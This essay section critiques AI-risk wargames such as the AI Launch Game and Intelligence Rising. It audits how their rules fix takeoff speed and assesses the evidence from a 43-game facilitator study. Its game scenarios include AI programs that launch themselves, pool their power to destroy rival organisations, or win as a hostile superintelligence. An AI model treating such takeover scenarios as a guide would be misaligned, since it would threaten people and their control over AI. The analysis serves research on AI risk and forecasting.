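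Real companies don't have a last turn, and OpenAI paused about two weeks of training in August 2026 over a model far less powerful than anything at the top of this tree. The teams' refusal to wait shows how strongly people can feel pressed to race when they expect no second chance, but it is weak evidence that companies would never delay. A better test would keep the number of turns secret and let a team that reaches the top level continue its safety research for as long as it dares. Its rivals would have time to catch up, attack or agree to wait too.

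### Do these devices weaken the explosion?

One objection to these devices is that if an AI surpasses people at everything, human choices shouldn't matter, so a game in which they do matter must contain a weaker AI. This is true of some of the devices. A fixed list of powers limits the AI to what the game's designer could imagine, and having an unaided human play the AI limits it to human plans. Keeping rival AIs close in capability rules out the case in which one system gets far ahead of the rest.

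But the objection is mistaken, because an AI can be very capable without controlling events. When the pace is fixed, the AI becomes exactly as capable as the scenario requires, and players matter because they act before it is finished. They can also matter afterwards if the AI is willing to take instructions, and the decisions of whoever it obeys then matter more than before. In Kwa's second game, one of the AI's goals was to follow its developer's rules, so during a power struggle at an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote the AI's instructions.

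A facilitator can also make the AI too strong. When players agree that a superintelligence would surely find some way to win, they have assumed the ending, and nothing they did earlier could have changed it. The assumption may be correct, but the game adds no evidence for it.

If the designer believes that a hostile superintelligence would win at once, letting it win is the honest choice. One commenter on *Two AI risk related game design ideas* doubted that anyone would enjoy playing against an opponent smarter than themselves, because losing isn't fun. Another replied that a game needs the possibility of losing. In a four-hour exercise, people may accept a defeat after two hours if they get another attempt. The facilitator can restart from the last turn on which the teams think they could have changed the result. Secretly rerolling the AI's values keeps the players from relying on what they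 learned the first time.

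## Checking what takeoff a finished game implies and what its results show

When a group replays a game from an earlier turn, the players learn which of their decisions mattered, but both attempts use the same rules. A designer can find out what the rules contribute by running the game without players, so that everything that happens comes from the rules or the dice. *Models of Models* similarly recommends using computer simulation to help evaluate a military wargame's rules and choose its starting conditions. A run without players isn't a wargame in the usual sense, though. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) adopts Peter Perla's definition, which requires players' decisions to affect the sequence of events.

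### Auditing the rules before play

The audit has five steps:

1. Give every team a simple written policy, such as "put everything into research" or "stop at the last safe level".
2. Run the rules from the first turn to the last. If they use dice, run them about 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate a 50% chance to within about three percentage points.
3. Record the calendar time between milestones, the gain per turn, the value of a one-turn lead, and the number of decisions each team gets between the first warning and the end.
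4. Change one assumption and run everything again, then restore the original before changing the next.
5. Publish the results with the game, including the policies that the teams followed.

The value of a one-turn lead is a team's capability divided by that of an identical team one turn behind. It shows which growth law the designer has built into the game, even if nobody wrote an equation. If the value shrinks towards 1 as the game goes on, growth is slower than exponential. If it stays constant, growth is exponential, and if it keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential.

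Simple policies are crude, but anyone can check them. Language models would make livelier substitutes for players, but several recent papers give reasons for caution. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that leading models adopt more extreme policies than people do in idealised AI races. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit, partly because a model that rules on actions also determines what becomes true in the game. A designer can still use models to look for loopholes in the rules, because a loophole exists whether a person or a model finds it.

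An experiment in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) shows why it helps to change only one assumption at a time. AI players played out a border crisis between two nuclear powers, and the crisis stayed below the level of war. Giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons didn't change that. When League and Dawson instead gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. League and Dawson can't explain why their results differ from his, because their game departed from his in at least two ways and they ran each version only a few times.

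Publication matters because readers usually see only a game's outcome. Goldblum and Reddie, quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame SITREP 230322 N5/N7 Plans/Design* (2023), suggest that the game manual may be as important as the findings. A table of audit results is shorter than a manual and gives readers more information about the assumed takeoff.

### The AI Launch Game

The AI Launch Game is easy to audit because its rules are public and complete. If every player spends each turn on power, a one-turn lead gives a player about 1.02 times a rival's power at the start, 3.1 times on the seventh turn and about 9,500 times on the tenth, so growth is much faster than exponential.

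The dice determine only who is still in control when this game ends, not when it ends. A program that launches itself works only on increasing its own power, as a racing player was already doing, so some program passes 10 billion after 11 turns in every run. With four racing players, the chance that at least one program has launched itself is 52% by turn 9 and 97% by turn 10. Everybody then loses, because nobody has done any safety work and even the luckiest final roll is too high for a safety score of 101. So when reckless players lose a real session, the designer fixed that result in advance.

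If the first warning is the first roll that could cause a launch, a racing player makes only 1.25 more decisions on average. The table shows how this and two other measures change when the designer alters one rule.

| Version of the rules | Turns until power passes 10 billion | Value of a one-turn lead when danger begins | Average decisions left once danger begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 11 | 9.9 | 1.25 |
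| Starting power of 102 instead of 101 | 10 | 5.7 | 1.25 |
| No rounding | 11 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Power multiplied by the square root of power/100 | 17 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Removing the rounding gives players more decisions once danger begins but doesn't change the length of the game, so a designer who recorded only the end date would miss the effect. Weakening the feedback adds six turns but, on average, less than one decision after the warning, so most of the extra time comes while players still feel safe.

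The ratio between two programs' power also doesn't show how much advantage the leader has. A player who deliberately launches a program one turn before everyone else reaches a power of 10 billion first, whether the lead in power is 2% or a factor of 9,500. In an optional variant, launched programs can join forces to destroy an organisation whose program has less than a tenth of their combined power. Two attackers with a power of 986 each can't destroy a rival one turn behind, at 314. A turn later they can, because the rival's 986 is 5% of their combined 19,460. The audit should record the turn on which a lead first allows an action like this.

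The same choices and dice rolls can produce a slow or a fast takeoff, depending on how much time each turn represents. The game has no world output, but a designer can apply Christiano's test to power instead. If each turn is a year, the takeoff is slow, because power nearly triples over four years, from 107 to 314, before it first doubles in a single year. If each turn is a month, power grows almost ninety-million-fold in ten months with no four-year doubling beforehand, which is a fast takeoff.

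### Intelligence Rising

The same audit of Intelligence Rising is incomplete because the public rules cover only part of the game. The table combines what *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, CSER, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose.

| Audit question | What the public rules provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time between milestones | Four to six rounds of two years each, and four technology levels | How many discoveries a team needs to complete a level |
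| Gain per turn | The odds of a successful project, and examples of the rewards | Starting talent, most of the rewards, and how much capability a level adds |
| Value of a one-turn lead | Victory for a team whose power stays three points ahead for a full turn | How quickly better AI adds to a team's power |
| Decisions between first warning and end | Two policy actions per team per round, at least one of them public | How many rounds usually separate a warning from the top level |

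By these figures, a game covers eight to 12 years and each team gets eight to 12 policy actions. CSER reports that sessions often span 10 to 14 years, so some must run longer than the slides suggest. An outsider can't calculate the takeoff speed, because the public rules don't specify how many successful projects a level takes. Suppose a team attempts one project per round and rolls three dice each time, which gives it a 70% chance of success. If a level takes one success, the team would reach the top level by round 4 in 24% of games and by round 6 in 74%. If a level takes two successes, no team can reach the top within six rounds.

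Even the complete rulebook would leave gaps because, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge, the game needs a lot of on-the-spot judgement from the facilitator, for example when a government tries to nationalise a company. The designers could narrow these gaps by writing down their usual rulings and including them when they audit the game.

### How the study of 43 games worked

The most extensive published evidence from AI exercises is the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. The study is based on what facilitators remember and think. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated all the games, sometimes together. All three had also helped design the game, and they co-wrote the paper.

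After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, by how prominent they had been. The facilitators completed 17 forms, covering 40% of the games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any games, gave each of the three facilitators a summary of their own forms. Each then listed answers to three questions about lessons for policymakers, recurring patterns of play and changes in their own views. Saeri led a session in which the three grouped their answers and discussed them.

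This procedure is better than casual recollection because the facilitators wrote down their answers separately before comparing them. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. More than half the games had no form to check memories against, and dramatic games are probably easier to remember than dull ones. Words such as "often" and "usually" in the paper are therefore not measured frequencies.

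The players weren't typical of governments or companies either. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Expert players probably made the technical decisions more realistic, but they may also have come expecting a race, since many had probably read the same arguments as the designers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose most of these limits and call for other teams to build and run their own games.

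### Could the rules produce the ties?

Teams in the study reached the top level on the final turn, which is expected because reaching it usually ends the game. It is more interesting that several teams often reached it at the same time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't test whether the rules cause this, so the following calculation analyzes a simplified game and is not one of their findings.

Suppose again that each level takes one success and every team has a 70% chance of success per turn. The teams roll separately and never interact. The table shows how often at least two teams tie for first to reach the top level.

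| Version | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels, two-year turns | 21% | 44% |
| Eight levels of half the size, one-year turns | 14% | 27% |
| Four levels, with the third shared as soon as anyone completes it | 54% | 92% |

With four teams, ties are common even when the teams share no discoveries. Smaller levels and shorter turns together reduce ties by more than a third. If teams share the third level, as can happen when a breakthrough is announced, ties are almost inevitable.

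Turn length also matters by itself. Two companies that would finish six months apart finish in the same two-year turn three times out of four, but never in the same three-month turn.

These calculations show that the rules could produce frequent ties, but the paper gives no count of actual ties to compare with the table. Results in played games may differ from the calculations because teams vary in talent, steal from each other and sometimes go to war. Real AI races may also be close, in which case a realistic game should produce ties. The designers could investigate by replaying the research dice from recorded games with smaller levels, or with no shared discoveries. A facilitator who wants to avoid artificial ties can roll for the month in which each project succeeds. In a two-year turn, two successful teams would then have a 1 in 24 chance of finishing in the same month.

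### A pace the designers chose

The designers of Intelligence Rising have always been open about making AI progress faster than their own median forecasts. In their earlier paper, Avin and colleagues listed this as a limitation and said they wanted a familiar geopolitical setting because they couldn't realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100. They also wanted a more dramatic game and thought decision-makers should prepare for rapid change in case it came. They said they explained this bias in the debrief after every game.

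The faster pace was an assumption of the game and not a result of play, so the fact that it later proved more accurate than those forecasts is no reason to trust the rest of the game more. The pace would have been the same, and just as accurate, if the teams had played differently or not played at all. Lawfare makes the general point about military wargames that somebody has to supply all the relevant facts of a hypothetical scenario as assumptions.

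The match is also weak evidence that the designers judged the speed of AI progress well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on all the benchmark and computing questions that came due in 2024 or 2025. Almost any designer who assumed faster progress than the consensus forecast would therefore have looked prescient, even one who did so only to fit the game into an afternoon.

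Finally, the comparison ends in 2024, when AI was far from the top of the game's technology tree and any takeoff was still to come. As with the growth law, a good match over the first few years can't show whether progress then explodes or levels off.

### What players' decisions can show

War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* explains that games can't validate a conclusion without other analysis, because they involve people making decisions in an artificial environment. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* therefore went too far when it reported that the Intelligence Rising project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. The War on the Rocks article also says that a wargame isn't the best way to get a numerical answer, which applies to many arguments about takeoff speed.

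Games are more useful for studying decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting what people will decide in a conflict. Experts and novices both forecast badly when asked to imagine themselves in the other person's position, but groups who acted out the conflict were much more accurate. This is good evidence for role-play as a method, though those conflicts were between ordinary people and organisations with familiar options. Nobody has checked whether role-play keeps this advantage when one side has an AI that can do a year's research in a week.

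The results of Intelligence Rising reflect both its rules and its players' decisions. Government players tended to respond to problems only after AI products had caused them, and some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were pursuing the most advanced AI in the game. Global stability, a score that starts at 7 out of 10, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. This fall is partly a result of the rules, because the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. An audit in which governments do nothing would show how much of the fall happens anyway. The decision to wait was the players' own, so it is a finding about what these people did when AI advanced at this pace and they had two actions every two years.

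Theft is another example. Players who had neglected security while they were ahead were often shocked late in the game to discover that a rival had stolen their most advanced AI. The rules set the odds of a successful theft, but the neglect was the players' own, so a company could reasonably respond by examining its own security.

A game can be informative even if its rules are wrong. In *Professional wargaming*, Curry (2020) examined declassified military games going back to the British War Office rules of 1896 and found significant errors, yet concluded that such games are still invaluable. An error in the assumed pace of AI progress matters most when the lesson depends on that pace. If players neglect security in a ten-year takeoff, they would probably neglect it in a one-year takeoff too. But a conclusion that governments have no time to pass a law might no longer hold if the designer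 doubled the length of the takeoff.

Organisers can test whether takeoff speed affects the outcome by running the same exercise at two speeds. Suppose six groups play a one-year takeoff and six play a three-year takeoff, and the government waits for a disaster before acting in five of the fast games and two of the slow ones. Even if speed made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 12% of the time by chance. Settling the question would take dozens of games, which few organisers can run, but they can record why each government waited. A slower takeoff would help a team that wanted to act but ran out of turns, though not one that never saw the danger.
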